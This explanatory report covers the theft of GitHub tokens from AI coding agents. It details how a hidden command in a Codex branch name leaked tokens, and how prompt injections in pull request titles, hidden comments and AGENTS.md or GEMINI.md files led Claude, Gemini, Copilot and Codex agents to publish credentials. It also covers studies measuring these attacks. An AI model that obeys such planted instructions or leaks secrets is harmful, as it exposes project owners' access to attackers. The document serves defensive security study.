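# Theft of GitHub OAuth tokens from coding agents and the spread of access across repositories

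## How a coding agent gets access to GitHub

In March 2026 Phantom Labs, the research arm of the security company BeyondTrust, disclosed a flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An attacker could hide commands in the name of a GitHub branch, and when somebody else set Codex to work on that branch, the commands could steal the token that gave Codex access to that person's repositories. Access from one theft could have spread widely because people from several organisations may use the same repository, especially an open-source one, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise*. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

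A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits code, runs commands and proposes changes with little supervision. It needs a credential, which is proof of permission, to work on a private GitHub project or to change any project on GitHub. A token is a credential made of a long string of characters that software presents instead of a password. The harm a stolen token can do depends mostly on what its owner allowed when connecting the agent.

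### Repositories, branches and workflows

GitHub is a service that stores software projects. Each project usually has its own repository, which holds its files and a history of who changed what. Cloning a repository means copying it to another machine. Anyone can clone a public repository, but cloning a private one requires a credential.

Developers usually make changes on a branch, a separate line of work with a name such as "fix-login", instead of editing a project's main version directly. They save their changes as commits and push the commits to GitHub. One branch, usually "main", is the default, and tools tend to use it unless someone picks another. When the work is ready, its author opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. Colleagues can read the diff (the lines added and removed), comment and approve on the pull request's page. The repository's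 owners can require a review or passing tests before GitHub accepts the merge. These rules also apply to agents. According to *GitHub repositories and permissions*, Mistral's guide to its own coding agent, the agent can push changes and open pull requests but cannot bypass required reviews or protected branches.

A repository can also contain workflow files, which the GitHub Actions service runs automatically. Each file specifies an event, such as a new pull request, and the commands to run when it occurs. Teams use workflows to test code, publish releases and update live websites. These jobs often need their own passwords and keys, such as those for a cloud provider. Teams store them in GitHub as Actions secrets, and GitHub supplies them to the jobs that request them. Someone with access to a repository may therefore be able to reach systems outside GitHub.

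### Connecting Codex to a repository

Codex can run on a developer's own computer or in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, a local session works on files already on the machine, while a cloud session clones the repository into an isolated environment. This environment is a container, a computing space with its own files and programs. It starts without the user's project, so Codex has to fetch the code from GitHub, which requires permission.

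The permission comes through a GitHub App, a registered integration with listed permissions that an account installs on chosen repositories. OpenAI's app is the ChatGPT GitHub Connector. OpenAI's *Admin Setup* describes the procedure for companies. Someone selects "Connect to GitHub" and authorises the connector for their own account. They choose where to install it, typically the company's main GitHub organisation, and select the repositories that Codex may use, which a GitHub administrator may have to approve. Finally, they create an environment, which is Codex's saved setup for tasks on a repository.

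This procedure involves two separate grants, according to *Connecting GitHub to OpenAI Codex*, a help page from the software company Noibu. Authorisation proves the user's identity and, by itself, lets Codex see the user's GitHub profile but no repository contents. Codex gets access to the contents when an administrator approves the app and picks the repositories. So a developer can authorise Codex and still find a repository missing because nobody has installed the app there.

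An app also has a list of what it may do in the repositories it covers. OpenAI's *Set up the GitHub Enterprise app template in ChatGPT* suggests read-only access to things like file contents and issues (GitHub's name for bug reports and requests) for an assistant that only answers questions about code. OpenAI's *Connecting GitHub to ChatGPT* explains that the ordinary GitHub app in ChatGPT can only read, so a user who wants to edit and push code has to use Codex, whose connector also requests write access.

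### The course of a Codex cloud task

To have Codex fix a failing test, a developer picks the repository's environment and a branch, then types the request. They can also start from GitHub, by mentioning @codex in a pull request comment, or from the chat service Slack. The steps below come from OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, which describes the product before OpenAI relaunched it in September 2026.

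OpenAI first prepares a container with the repository's code at the chosen branch. Cloning a private repository requires a credential, so the token is needed before the model does anything. According to SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft*, the container passed the token in plain text during cloning, which is when BeyondTrust's researchers could capture it.

Preparing a container takes time, so Codex caches the prepared state for up to 12 hours. A cached container has the default branch checked out. When a new task resumes from the cache, Codex switches to the branch the user chose. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shares the cache.

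Next, in the setup phase, scripts download and install the project's dependencies (the outside software packages it relies on) from the internet. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* states that setup scripts run with full internet access.

The agent phase begins after setup. In this phase, the model runs terminal commands in a loop to edit files, run tests and check its work, following any test commands that the project's developers have put in a file named AGENTS.md. The container is now offline by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it also no longer holds the secrets that the user configured for setup. A user can turn internet access back on, for all domains or only approved ones, but in a company workspace an administrator must first allow this.

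The offline default is a sensible precaution against a model tricked into sending data out. It does much less against hostile commands that run earlier, while the container still has a connection, such as those the branch-name flaw allowed.

When the model stops, Codex shows an answer and a diff of the files it changed. The user can ask for further work or have Codex open a pull request. Opening a pull request requires writing to GitHub, so Codex again needs a credential, and it must have write access.

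At the end of September 2026, OpenAI released a new version of Codex cloud, which VeitB announced on the company's developer forum in *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (2026). Its main new feature is the reusable environment. According to CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026), a user selects one or more repositories, Codex works out and tests the setup, and the user publishes the result. Each new task starts from that published state in its own isolated workspace, while an existing task keeps its own files, including uncommitted changes. The user can share an environment with colleagues and sets its network policy separately from its repository access. CodeReport Global recommends starting with a preset for package managers or a custom list of domains. Allowing a domain only makes it reachable, and a program still needs a credential to do anything there.

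### What happens when a user clicks "authorise"

GitHub and most other large services handle this kind of permission with OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without telling it the password. In the usual web version the exchange goes like this:

1. The user asks to connect GitHub, and the application sends their browser to a page on GitHub's own site.
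2. The user signs in there, with a second factor such as a phone code if the account requires one. GitHub shows which application wants access and for what.
3. The user approves. GitHub sends the browser back to the application with a temporary code.
4. The application's server sends that code to GitHub together with a secret that identifies the application, and GitHub returns a token.
5. The application attaches the token to every request it makes on the user's behalf.

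The application first receives a temporary code instead of the token because the code travels through the browser, where it might end up in a history or a log. A thief who found the code there would normally still need the application's secret to exchange it for a token. The token itself works without that secret. It is a bearer token, which means GitHub checks that it is valid and covers the request, but not who is presenting it. Anyone who holds the token can therefore use it without repeating the password and second-factor checks from step 2.

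Anyone who has a token can normally use it, but a company can turn on an IP allow list, which makes GitHub refuse requests from any address not on it. A thief who copied a token to a server elsewhere would then have trouble using it on that company's repositories. OpenAI tells companies that use an allow list to add its own addresses, so commands running inside a Codex container would presumably still get through. A token also stops working once it expires or someone revokes it.

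### Four kinds of GitHub credential

A GitHub App such as the Codex connector can use two kinds of token. A user access token lets the app act on behalf of a particular person, and the app can do only what both that person's rights and its own permissions allow. An installation access token lets the app act as itself, but only on the repositories where one account installed it and within the permissions that account granted.

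A user creates a personal access token by hand in GitHub's settings, with no app involved, and pastes it into a script or tool. The older "classic" type carries broad permissions, called scopes, across the repositories its owner can reach. The fine-grained type is limited to chosen repositories and specific permissions.

The last kind is the workflow token, which appears in workflow files as GITHUB_TOKEN. GitHub Actions gives each automated job one that lasts as long as the job. The author of a workflow can restrict the token's permissions in the workflow file, and GitHub recommends granting only what the workflow needs, such as permission to read the code and write pull requests.

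Most press accounts of the March disclosure describe a stolen "OAuth token". Here that means a GitHub App user access token, because the Codex connector is a GitHub App and the token came from a user's authorisation. The term "OAuth token" can mislead because GitHub also has an older type of integration, the OAuth app, whose tokens have broad scopes and aren't limited to a list of chosen repositories.

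Sources differ slightly on which token Codex uses. A setup guide from Chico State, a California university, says that Codex uses short-lived installation tokens and doesn't mention user tokens. According to SC Media, BeyondTrust's researchers got a user's OAuth token from a task the user had started in Codex, and an installation access token when someone mentioned @codex on GitHub. The kind of token most likely depended on how the task began, at least in the version the researchers tested. OpenAI may have changed this since.

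### Command injection, prompt injection and lateral movement

Command injection is a flaw in which a program runs text as a shell command when it should have treated the text as data. A shell is a program that carries out typed commands, and some characters have a special meaning in it. A semicolon, for instance, separates one command from the next. If a website deletes files by pasting the name a visitor types into a delete command, a visitor who types a name, a semicolon and a second command can make the shell run both commands. Command injection doesn't require AI, and it didn't in the Codex case, where the dangerous text was a branch name. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent it, by checking the text and passing it to the shell in a form that can't be run as a command.

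In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text where a model will read it, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue whose description contains hidden instructions. A web page or a software package's README file could also contain them. Prompt injection is harder to rule out than command injection because a shell has a fixed list of special characters, while any sentence might work as an instruction to a language model.

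Lateral movement is the use of one compromised account or system to get into others. An attacker with a stolen GitHub token could move from the repository where the theft took place to every other repository the token covers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026), this is most likely at large companies, because they may grant Codex broad permissions across many repositories.

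*Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes a September 2026 case in which researchers at the security startup Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal monorepo, a single repository that holds many projects, in less than 72 hours. They began with a bug in OpenAI's community forum, then took over employees' ChatGPT accounts, and got into the monorepo through one employee's Codex environment. They opened one harmless pull request and stopped without reading the source code, so it is unknown how much further they could have gone.

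## How a GitHub token could be taken from a Codex container

Phantom Labs researchers were studying how Codex connects to GitHub when they noticed an obfuscated OAuth token that soon expired, according to SecurityWeek. They looked for a way to extract such a token and use it while it was still valid. After a long and complex project, they found a simple flaw. Codex put the name of a GitHub branch into a shell command without first making the name safe.

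The hostile commands ran before the model started work, so the attacker did not have to trick it. Even a model that recognised every prompt injection would not have prevented the theft.

### How the branch name reached a shell

When a user starts a cloud task, their browser sends OpenAI's servers an HTTP POST request, the type of message browsers use to submit forms. *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Credentials via Command Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that the request contained the branch name and an identifier for the environment. It also contained the user's prompt, according to *AI Security*, a forum post by hasamba that summarises BeyondTrust's report. The attack used the branch field. Tyler Jespersen of Phantom Labs, quoted in The Hacker News, wrote that an attacker could "smuggle arbitrary commands through the GitHub branch name parameter".

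According to SecurityV0 (2026), when OpenAI's servers prepared the container, they pasted the name into a "git clone" command without quotation marks around it. Quotation marks generally tell a shell to treat text as a single item. Without them, the shell acts on any special characters in the text. A name such as "fix-login" contains none, so Codex worked normally for almost everyone and the mistake was easy to miss. If a name contained special characters followed by further commands, the shell ran those commands too.

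GitHub accepted such names because they are valid. Git, the version-tracking program that GitHub's repositories use, forbids spaces and some other characters in branch names, but allows several that have a special meaning in a shell, including the semicolon and the dollar sign. These are harmless in Git, which never runs a branch name as a command. A program that passes the name to a shell has to make it safe first.

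The flaw affected the ChatGPT website, Codex's command-line program, its code editor extension and its software development kit, which programmers use to build Codex into their own tools. This list comes from BeyondTrust's press release in TahawulTech's *GitHub tokens at risk as AI coding agent flaw exposed*. The Hacker News places the flaw in the backend API, the interface on OpenAI's servers that receives requests from other programs. If all four products sent their cloud tasks to this API, a single mistake on the servers would explain why the flaw affected them all.

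### Where the commands found the token

One way to give Git the token it needs to clone a repository is to include the token in the repository's web address. Git then saves the address, including the token, as the remote URL in the new copy's settings so that later commands can reuse it. Any program that can read those settings can also read the token.

Apostol reports that the researchers injected commands that printed the remote URL, which contained the user's OAuth token in clear text. On its site, BeyondTrust calls the stolen credentials GitHub User Access Tokens.

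The commands ran with the same privileges as the agent's own process, according to *The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens* (2026), an article about the flaw and Codex's defences. They could therefore reach the token without getting past any further protection. They could also read the secrets that the user had stored in the environment, hasamba reports. For example, a team that had given its setup scripts a password for a private package server could have had that password stolen along with the GitHub token.

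The commands then had to send the token out of the container, which was still online during setup. According to hasamba, the container's traffic went through a proxy, a server that forwards requests to their destination. The proxy did not stop the researchers from sending tokens to their own server. A request carrying a stolen token looks much like any other web request, so a proxy that accepts any destination is unlikely to block it.

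### Why removing the token came too late

Codex removes secrets and, by default, goes offline before the agent phase. The commands in a branch name ran earlier, while Codex was preparing the repository, so they could send the token out immediately. They could also copy the token to another file, where it would remain after Codex removed the original.

Git needed the token for the clone, so OpenAI could not have solved this by removing the token sooner. Whenever a container clones a private repository with its own token, other commands in the container may be able to read that token for a time. OpenAI could shorten that time, but it also had to keep hostile commands from running during it.

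### How the researchers disguised the branch name

Most useful shell commands contain spaces. A command that sends data to a server, for instance, needs a space between the program's name and the server's address. GitHub does not allow spaces in branch names, so the researchers could not write such a command directly into one.

The researchers used a built-in variable in Bash, a widely used shell, called the internal field separator. Bash replaces a reference to a variable with the variable's stored value, which in this case includes a space by default. The researchers put a reference to the variable wherever they needed a space. GitHub accepted the name because it contained only permitted characters. Bash later replaced each reference with a space and ran the resulting command, as SC Media explains.

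The name still looked odd, and a developer who saw it in a list of branches might have become suspicious. The researchers therefore hid most of it with 94 ideographic spaces (Unicode U+3000), which are wide blank characters used in Chinese and Japanese typesetting. Git treats them as ordinary characters, so GitHub's ban on spaces does not apply to them. The Codex interface showed only the harmless beginning of the name, "main".

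The 94 spaces were followed by a short instruction meaning "or true", which tells Bash to treat a step as successful even if it has failed. Accounts differ on why the researchers needed it. TechRadar's *The invisible threat hidden in clear view* reports that Bash ignores ideographic spaces. SC Media reports that the spaces would have caused an error, which the instruction prevented. SC Media's explanation is more likely, because Bash normally separates words only at ordinary spaces, tabs and line breaks, so it would have tried to read the ideographic spaces as part of a word. An error during setup could have stopped the task or alerted the user.

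A disguised branch does nothing until somebody runs Codex on it. The researchers pointed out that an attacker could make that more likely by setting it as the repository's default branch. A developer who accepted the default would then see the name "main", which most developers expect, and would have little reason to check further. But only a repository's administrators can change its default branch on GitHub, so an ordinary contributor could create the disguised branch but would have to wait for somebody to choose it.

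### Reading the token from one's own task

The researchers first extracted a token from a task they had started themselves. According to Apostol, the injected commands wrote the remote URL to a file. The researchers then asked Codex to return the file's contents, and the answer included the GitHub token.

This worked even though the container goes offline before the model starts. The injected commands saved the token to a file during setup, and the model read the file during the agent phase. The researchers received the token in Codex's ordinary answer, so they didn't need an outside server or an internet connection for the model.

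This version of the attack exposed only the token of the person who ran the task, who already had the same rights on GitHub, so it was of limited use against anyone else. It mattered because it proved that commands in the branch field could reach a working token. An attacker who had taken over someone's ChatGPT account could also have used it to get that person's GitHub token.

### Stealing tokens from the users of a shared repository

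Expert Insights' *AI Coding Agents Can Be Tricked Into Leaking Your GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that, after obtaining a single token, the team worked out how to collect tokens automatically from many users. They put the commands in the name of a real GitHub branch. When another person chose that branch in Codex, that person's browser sent the name, including the commands, to OpenAI. The attacker did not need access to the victim's computer or ChatGPT account.

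The attack then went like this:

1. The attacker creates a branch with the disguised name in a repository that other people use.
2. A colleague starts a Codex task on the branch, perhaps because it is the default.
3. Codex prepares a container with the colleague's GitHub token and runs the commands hidden in the name.
4. The commands send the token to the attacker's server.

The same branch would work on the next colleague without further work by the attacker. TechRadar reports that the researchers set up a simple web server on Amazon EC2, which rents out computers, and watched the incoming requests to check that the tokens arrived.

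The tokens expired quickly, so an attacker who read the server's log once a day might have found only expired ones. But a program could use each token within seconds of its arrival, so a short lifetime gives limited protection against a prepared attacker. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers built the automation needed to compromise several users of one repository.

Each stolen token gave the attacker its owner's access, which might include repositories the attacker could not otherwise open. This made the attack worthwhile even for someone who already had full access to the shared repository.

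The victim's employer would have had trouble noticing the theft. TechRadar points out that antivirus software and firewalls could not stop it, because the commands ran in OpenAI's cloud and not on the employer's computers or network.

### Stealing an installation token through a pull request

The researchers also found a way to steal the Codex connector's installation access token. They opened a pull request from the malicious branch and mentioned @codex in a comment. Codex started a container to review the code, created a task for that branch and ran the hidden commands. The commands sent the result to the researchers' server, according to BeyondTrust's description in The Hacker News.

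In this version, Codex took the hostile branch name from the pull request, so nobody had to choose the branch in Codex. According to OpenAI's documentation, a user can mention @codex in a comment to request a review or another task, such as fixing failed tests. Codex can then push a fix back to the branch if it has permission.

The researchers wrote the comment themselves. An attacker could have done the same, without waiting for a colleague to make a mistake, if Codex was active in the repository and accepted requests from the attacker's account. A reviewer could also have set off the theft unknowingly by mentioning @codex to request a check. Reviewers routinely do this for code they do not yet trust, so an unfamiliar branch was especially likely to reach Codex this way.

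### The route through a developer's own computer

BeyondTrust described another route that starts on a developer's machine. Codex's desktop applications keep the user's sign-in credentials in a file named auth.json. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Codex flaw let attackers steal GitHub access tokens through command injection* reports that they did so on Windows, macOS and Linux. An attacker who already had access to the machine, for example through malware, could copy the file and use the credentials to contact OpenAI's servers as that user.

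From there, the attacker could request the user's task history, open the containers' logs and extract GitHub tokens from them. A log records what a program did, including the text it printed, so a token may end up in the log if a command prints an address that contains it.

The token in an old log would probably have expired, so the attacker would need a very recent task or would have to start a new one. Starting a new one was probably possible. According to BeyondTrust's press release, tokens from developers' machines could be used to "replicate the attack via backend APIs", so an attacker with the victim's sign-in credentials could apparently run the branch-name attack from another computer.

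Some accounts wrongly say that the branch-name attack found the GitHub token in auth.json. *The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens* states that the injected commands read the token from that file inside the container. It cites Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens*, but that article describes auth.json as a file on the user's local computer. Hackread may have added to the confusion by writing that a thief could use "these tokens" to move through an organisation's GitHub environment, without mentioning the steps in between.

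Apostol's clearer description lists the other exposed credentials as OpenAI API keys, ID tokens, access tokens, refresh tokens and an account identifier, all belonging to a person's OpenAI account. The GitHub token came from the remote URL in the container. So auth.json did not contain a GitHub token, but a thief with the file could sign in to OpenAI's service as the victim and look for one there.

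Protecting auth.json would help against a thief on the developer's computer, but not against a hostile branch name in the cloud. *The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens* recommends several settings that restrict commands run by Codex's command-line program. Those settings can limit the damage from a similar flaw on a developer's machine, but they would not have stopped commands that ran in a container on OpenAI's servers.

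### What the attacker needed first

To steal a token with the branch-name attack, an attacker had to control a repository or have permission to create branches in someone else's.

An attacker can easily control a repository by creating one. SecurityV0 describes this form of the attack, in which the victim runs Codex on the attacker's repository. Getting the victim to do so is the hard part. An attacker might publish a useful-looking project and ask for help with a bug, but the victim would still have to give Codex access to the project and start a task on the right branch.

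The Codex flaw was most useful to an attacker who already had write access to a shared repository. Creating a branch requires that access, which an attacker could have as an employee or contractor, or could gain by taking over a contributor's account. The repository's other users are the potential victims, and many of them may use Codex every day.

Even with this requirement, the flaw gave an attacker more than write access already allows. A person with write access can read the project's code and propose malicious changes to it, but malicious code in a pull request may have to pass a review, where reviewers can see it in the diff. The commands in the branch name ran without a merge and did not appear in any file. They also gave the attacker other people's credentials, possibly including those of the project's administrators.

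It is unclear whether someone without write access could have used the pull request version of the attack. Outsiders normally contribute to public projects through a fork, their own copy of the repository, where they can name branches as they like. If Codex processed a fork's branch name in the same way when somebody requested a review, any outsider could have tried the attack. BeyondTrust's published example contains the phrase "our repository and branch", which does not show whether the attack would work from a fork.

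### Disclosure and repair

BeyondTrust reported the flaw through BugCrowd, a platform where outside researchers report security problems to companies. The fullest list of dates comes from hasamba. Hackread gives the same dates except 22 January.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | BeyondTrust reported the flaw to OpenAI. |
| 23 December 2025 | OpenAI released a hotfix, an urgent first repair, for the command injection. |
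| 22 January 2026 | OpenAI fixed what the timeline calls the GitHub branch shell escape. |
| 30 January 2026 | OpenAI strengthened the protection again and reduced the GitHub token's access. |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI rated the flaw Critical (Priority 1) and allowed BeyondTrust to publish. |
| 30 March 2026 | BeyondTrust published its findings. |

In this list, a shell escape is a way for text to break out of the command that contains it. "Shell escaping", by contrast, is a defence in which a program marks special characters so that the shell treats them as plain text.

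OpenAI released a hotfix within a week, but did not fix the branch shell escape until 22 January, 37 days after the report. The need for a second fix suggests that either the hotfix did not block every hostile branch name or Codex passed branch names to a shell in more than one place. The second explanation would fit OpenAI's documentation, which describes Codex cloning a repository with its default branch and later switching a cached container to the task's branch. Each step could involve a branch name.

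VPNCentral dates the end of the repairs to late January, while The Hacker News reports that OpenAI had patched the flaw as of 5 February. These dates are compatible, since the last technical change in the timeline came on 30 January and the 5 February entry concerns the rating and permission to publish. BeyondTrust then waited more than seven weeks before describing the method publicly.

OpenAI improved input validation and strengthened shell escaping for branch names in Codex, SiliconANGLE reports. Validation checks a name before Codex uses it and can reject one with suspicious characters, while escaping protects the shell if an unusual name gets through. OpenAI also tightened controls on how tokens are exposed inside containers and limited what the tokens could do and how long they lasted.

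Exactly how OpenAI changed the code is less certain. *The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens* states that OpenAI rewrote the commands to pass the branch name as a separate parameter instead of inserting it into the command text. That would be a sound fix, because a program can then pass the name directly to Git without a shell interpreting it. But the article cites CSO Online's *OpenAI patches twin leaks as Codex slips and ChatGPT spills* (2026), which reports only that OpenAI hardened the way it constructs commands. Outsiders cannot inspect the change because the code on OpenAI's servers is not public.

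SecurityV0 recommends passing branch names separately and rejecting those that contain shell substitutions or invisible characters. It also recommends that interfaces mark unusual spaces so that users can tell a disguised name from the real "main". The same care should apply to other text that outsiders can write, such as issue titles, file names and commit messages. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes a later Phantom Labs finding in which an attacker could use just the name of a software package to reach an AI agent's credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

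The flaw did not receive a CVE number, so it is not listed in the public catalogue that many companies use to track security problems. SecurityV0 attributes this to OpenAI's decision to handle the report through BugCrowd. OpenAI fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install an update, but a security team that relied on CVE alerts would not have learned from them that its developers' tokens had been at risk.

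### Whether anyone used the flaw

There is little support for the claim, made in two accounts, that there is no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw. *The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens* cites SecurityWeek for the claim, but SecurityWeek's article does not make it. The Hacker News reports no evidence of exploitation, but about a different flaw, which the security company Check Point found in ChatGPT.

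CSO Online attributes a similar statement to BeyondTrust's blog post, that no evidence of active exploitation had been reported. BeyondTrust's press release does not address this. BeyondTrust could know about its own tests and any attacks reported to it, but OpenAI would have the records of what ran in its containers. OpenAI did not immediately respond to CSO Online's questions.

A company that used Codex before the fixes could still look for signs of theft on GitHub. TechRadar advises checking access logs for suspicious API activity and searching repositories for branch names that contain Unicode spaces. A branch with such a name would be strong evidence of an attempted theft, although an attacker with write access could have deleted it.

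## Other ways GitHub credentials have leaked from coding agents

OpenAI has fixed the branch-name flaw, but in 2026 researchers also extracted credentials from a second OpenAI system and from agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The mistakes differed, but in each case an outsider could influence commands that had access to a working credential.

In some leaks, the model failed by following instructions that an attacker had planted in an issue or pull request. In others, the software around the model failed, or the credentials leaked from the developer's own computer. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who attacked their own test repositories. The rest includes documented attempts by strangers on public projects and at least two real thefts.

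### When the model follows an attacker's instructions

Many projects run an agent inside GitHub Actions. A workflow starts the agent when somebody opens an issue or a pull request, and the agent labels the issue or reviews the code. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) counted about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action in September 2026, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 that referred to Google's.

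Such a job usually holds a workflow token and an API key, a secret that lets the job use the model at the project's expense. The agent has to read strangers' text to do its work, so anyone with a GitHub account can try a prompt injection on it.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed that three widely used agents leaked credentials when they followed instructions an attacker had written on GitHub. The agent posts the stolen credential back on GitHub, so the attacker doesn't need a server. Guan worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University and named the method "Comment and Control", according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

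Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for vulnerabilities, followed commands in a pull request's title and published the project's Anthropic API key and workflow token as a security finding. Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its own API key in a public comment after reading a malicious issue. For GitHub's Copilot agent, the researchers put the instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display. The attack required a victim to assign the issue to Copilot, but the victim would have seen only a harmless request.

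Copilot was the best protected of the three. GitHub removed sensitive values from the environment where the agent's commands ran, scanned its commits for tokens and limited its connections with a firewall. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's own post, explains why these protections failed. The commands could still inspect the agent's other processes, which kept the sensitive values. The scanner looked for the usual prefixes of GitHub tokens, so it missed encoded tokens. The firewall had to allow connections to GitHub, and the agent pushed the encoded credentials there in an ordinary commit.

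All three companies confirmed the findings and paid rewards of $100 (Anthropic), $1,337 (Google) and $500 (GitHub). Their fixes were narrow. Anthropic rated the problem critical but blocked only the command that the attack had used, and Google added warnings to the agent's instructions. GitHub called the exposure a known architectural limitation. Guan, who had not tried to get fully past Anthropic's fix, told SecurityWeek that the attack on Claude would still work in principle with different wording.

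The disclosure was a demonstration, and not every project that used these agents was exposed. By default, GitHub withholds Actions secrets from workflows run on pull requests from forks, but a project loses that protection if it chooses a trigger that grants access to the secrets.

### How many workflows are open to this

*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) measured how common the weakness was, using a purpose-built tool called JAW on 112,568 workflows from active GitHub repositories. The paper is separate from the April disclosure, although it has almost the same name and Guan is one of its authors.

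JAW first checks whether an outsider's issue, comment or pull request can start an agent. It then runs the workflow to trace where the outsider's text appears in the prompt, and tests which commands the agent can execute. Finally, a language model writes an attack suited to that workflow and revises it after each failure.

Fendley and colleagues found that an attacker could hijack 4,174 of the workflows, or 3.7%. They chose recently active repositories, whether or not those used an agent, so the share is probably much higher among workflows with agents. They counted changing protected data and sending unauthorised requests as hijacking, as well as stealing credentials. But all nine GitHub examples listed in the paper involved credential theft, including those from the popular projects Streamlit, Langflow and OpenHands.

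The researchers copied each workflow to a private repository and used fake secrets, so no real ones leaked. The original projects may have had settings that would have stopped the attack, such as requiring a maintainer to approve each run. The researchers also allowed for attacks in which a maintainer unknowingly starts the agent, so some of the 4,174 may depend on a maintainer doing so.

In a smaller comparison, JAW succeeded against all nine combinations of agent and model tested. Two general methods for getting past a model's safeguards succeeded only against an agent that lacked strong limits on its commands. When the researchers withheld from JAW the conditions that start the agent, it failed in eight of the nine cases. An attacker therefore gains a lot from studying the workflow file, which anyone can read in a public repository.

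### Why the place of the instructions matters

Isbarov and colleagues tested whether an agent treats the same instructions differently depending on where it finds them. They used five workflows: two built on Claude and one each on Codex, Gemini and Cline, an open-source coding agent. For each test, they created a temporary repository, opened a real issue or pull request, and checked on GitHub what the agent had done.

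They tried eleven kinds of attack, some of them on several workflows, and 15 of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow succeeded. Ten of the 23 targeted credentials, and five of those succeeded. The other 13 were attempts to corrupt a code review, list private repositories or run up the project's bill for the model.

The most effective attacks used the files where projects keep guidance for agents (AGENTS.md for Codex, CLAUDE.md for Claude and GEMINI.md for Gemini). A stranger can add or change such a file in a pull request. The workflow fetches that version before anyone has approved it, and the agent treats it as guidance from the project's owner. The table shows how many models leaked the credential in each of the ten combinations.

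| Place of the instructions | Credential sought | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance file | Workflow token | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Guidance file | Gemini API key | Not applicable | Not applicable | 3 of 3 | Not applicable |
| Pull request description | Workflow token | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pull request description | Gemini API key | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0 of 3 | Not applicable |
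| Issue text | Workflow token | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

All three Gemini models refused to reveal the Gemini API key when the request was in the pull request's description, but revealed it when the same request was in GEMINI.md. Training a model to distrust pull request descriptions therefore blocks only one of the routes by which an attacker can make such a request.

Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest Claude and GPT models in the test, did not follow the guidance files, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did. The researchers ran each attack five times per model. The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than the leaks, because five failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to 43%.

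In the Codex workflow, the agent found the workflow token in the Git settings of the repository copy, where GitHub's standard step for fetching a repository had left it. BeyondTrust's commands had retrieved a token from much the same place. One line in the workflow file keeps the step from leaving the token there. In a separate test of defences, that line stopped three of nine attacks that arrived through pull requests, and the agents still completed all their legitimate tasks.

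The line did not protect the Gemini API key, which the agent needs while it runs. The key was at risk only because Isbarov and colleagues changed Google's workflow to use a trigger that gives secrets to pull requests from forks. Google documents this option with a security warning.

Attacks also gave different results on real workflows than in simulations. AgentDojo, a test suite in which agents use imitation tools, wrongly predicted that 10 of 14 attacks that worked on GitHub would fail. Two similar suites wrongly predicted that all 14 would fail. An imitation repository has no token in its Git settings, so there is nothing there to steal even if the model obeys the attacker.

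The researchers also tested an attack, suggested by Claude, that planted instructions in the error messages of a failed test so that a repair agent would attach a project's release label to unreviewed code. It worked every time from the repository owner's account. It never worked from an outsider's fork, because GitHub did not run the job that starts the agent.

### Attempts on public projects

Strangers have tried to steal credentials from coding agents on real projects, but researchers who searched hidden text for such attempts found few. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million public issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for text that GitHub does not display but an agent still receives. Software narrowed these to 5,251 candidates, which the researchers reviewed by hand.

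They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in every 3.3 million items. In 19 of them, the attacker wanted the agent's secrets. In 16, the attacker tried to use the agent for an unrelated task, such as starring the attacker's repositories. In the other eight, the attacker tried to forge the agent's verdict on an issue or a change.

The attackers chose their targets with some care. Nearly half of the 43 attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. In nine attacks, the attacker named the agent's tools or output fields, and so had probably read the workflow first.

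In July 2026, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report in Google's Gemini CLI repository. In a hidden comment, they instructed the agent that looks for duplicate reports to encode the workflow token and save it under a harmless-looking name, so that a later step might publish it. Encoding the token would have prevented GitHub from automatically masking it in logs.

Nakibly and Babo did not establish that any real agent had obeyed these attempted attacks. They replayed all 43 against five models, using imitation tools that recorded commands without running them. Four models never complied. The smallest and fastest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, followed eight attacks at least in part, including four of the 19 that sought secrets. Projects have good reason to choose a small, fast model for an agent that runs on every new issue, so those agents may be easier to attack than the stronger models'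 results suggest. When the researchers removed the hidden comments, no model carried out an attack.

Security researchers may have carried out some of the 43 attacks. The study left out openly labelled, harmless tests, but six of the attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack has worked. A criminal could use the same services. The count also leaves out instructions in plain sight, so it would not include an attack like Guan's, which used a pull request's title.

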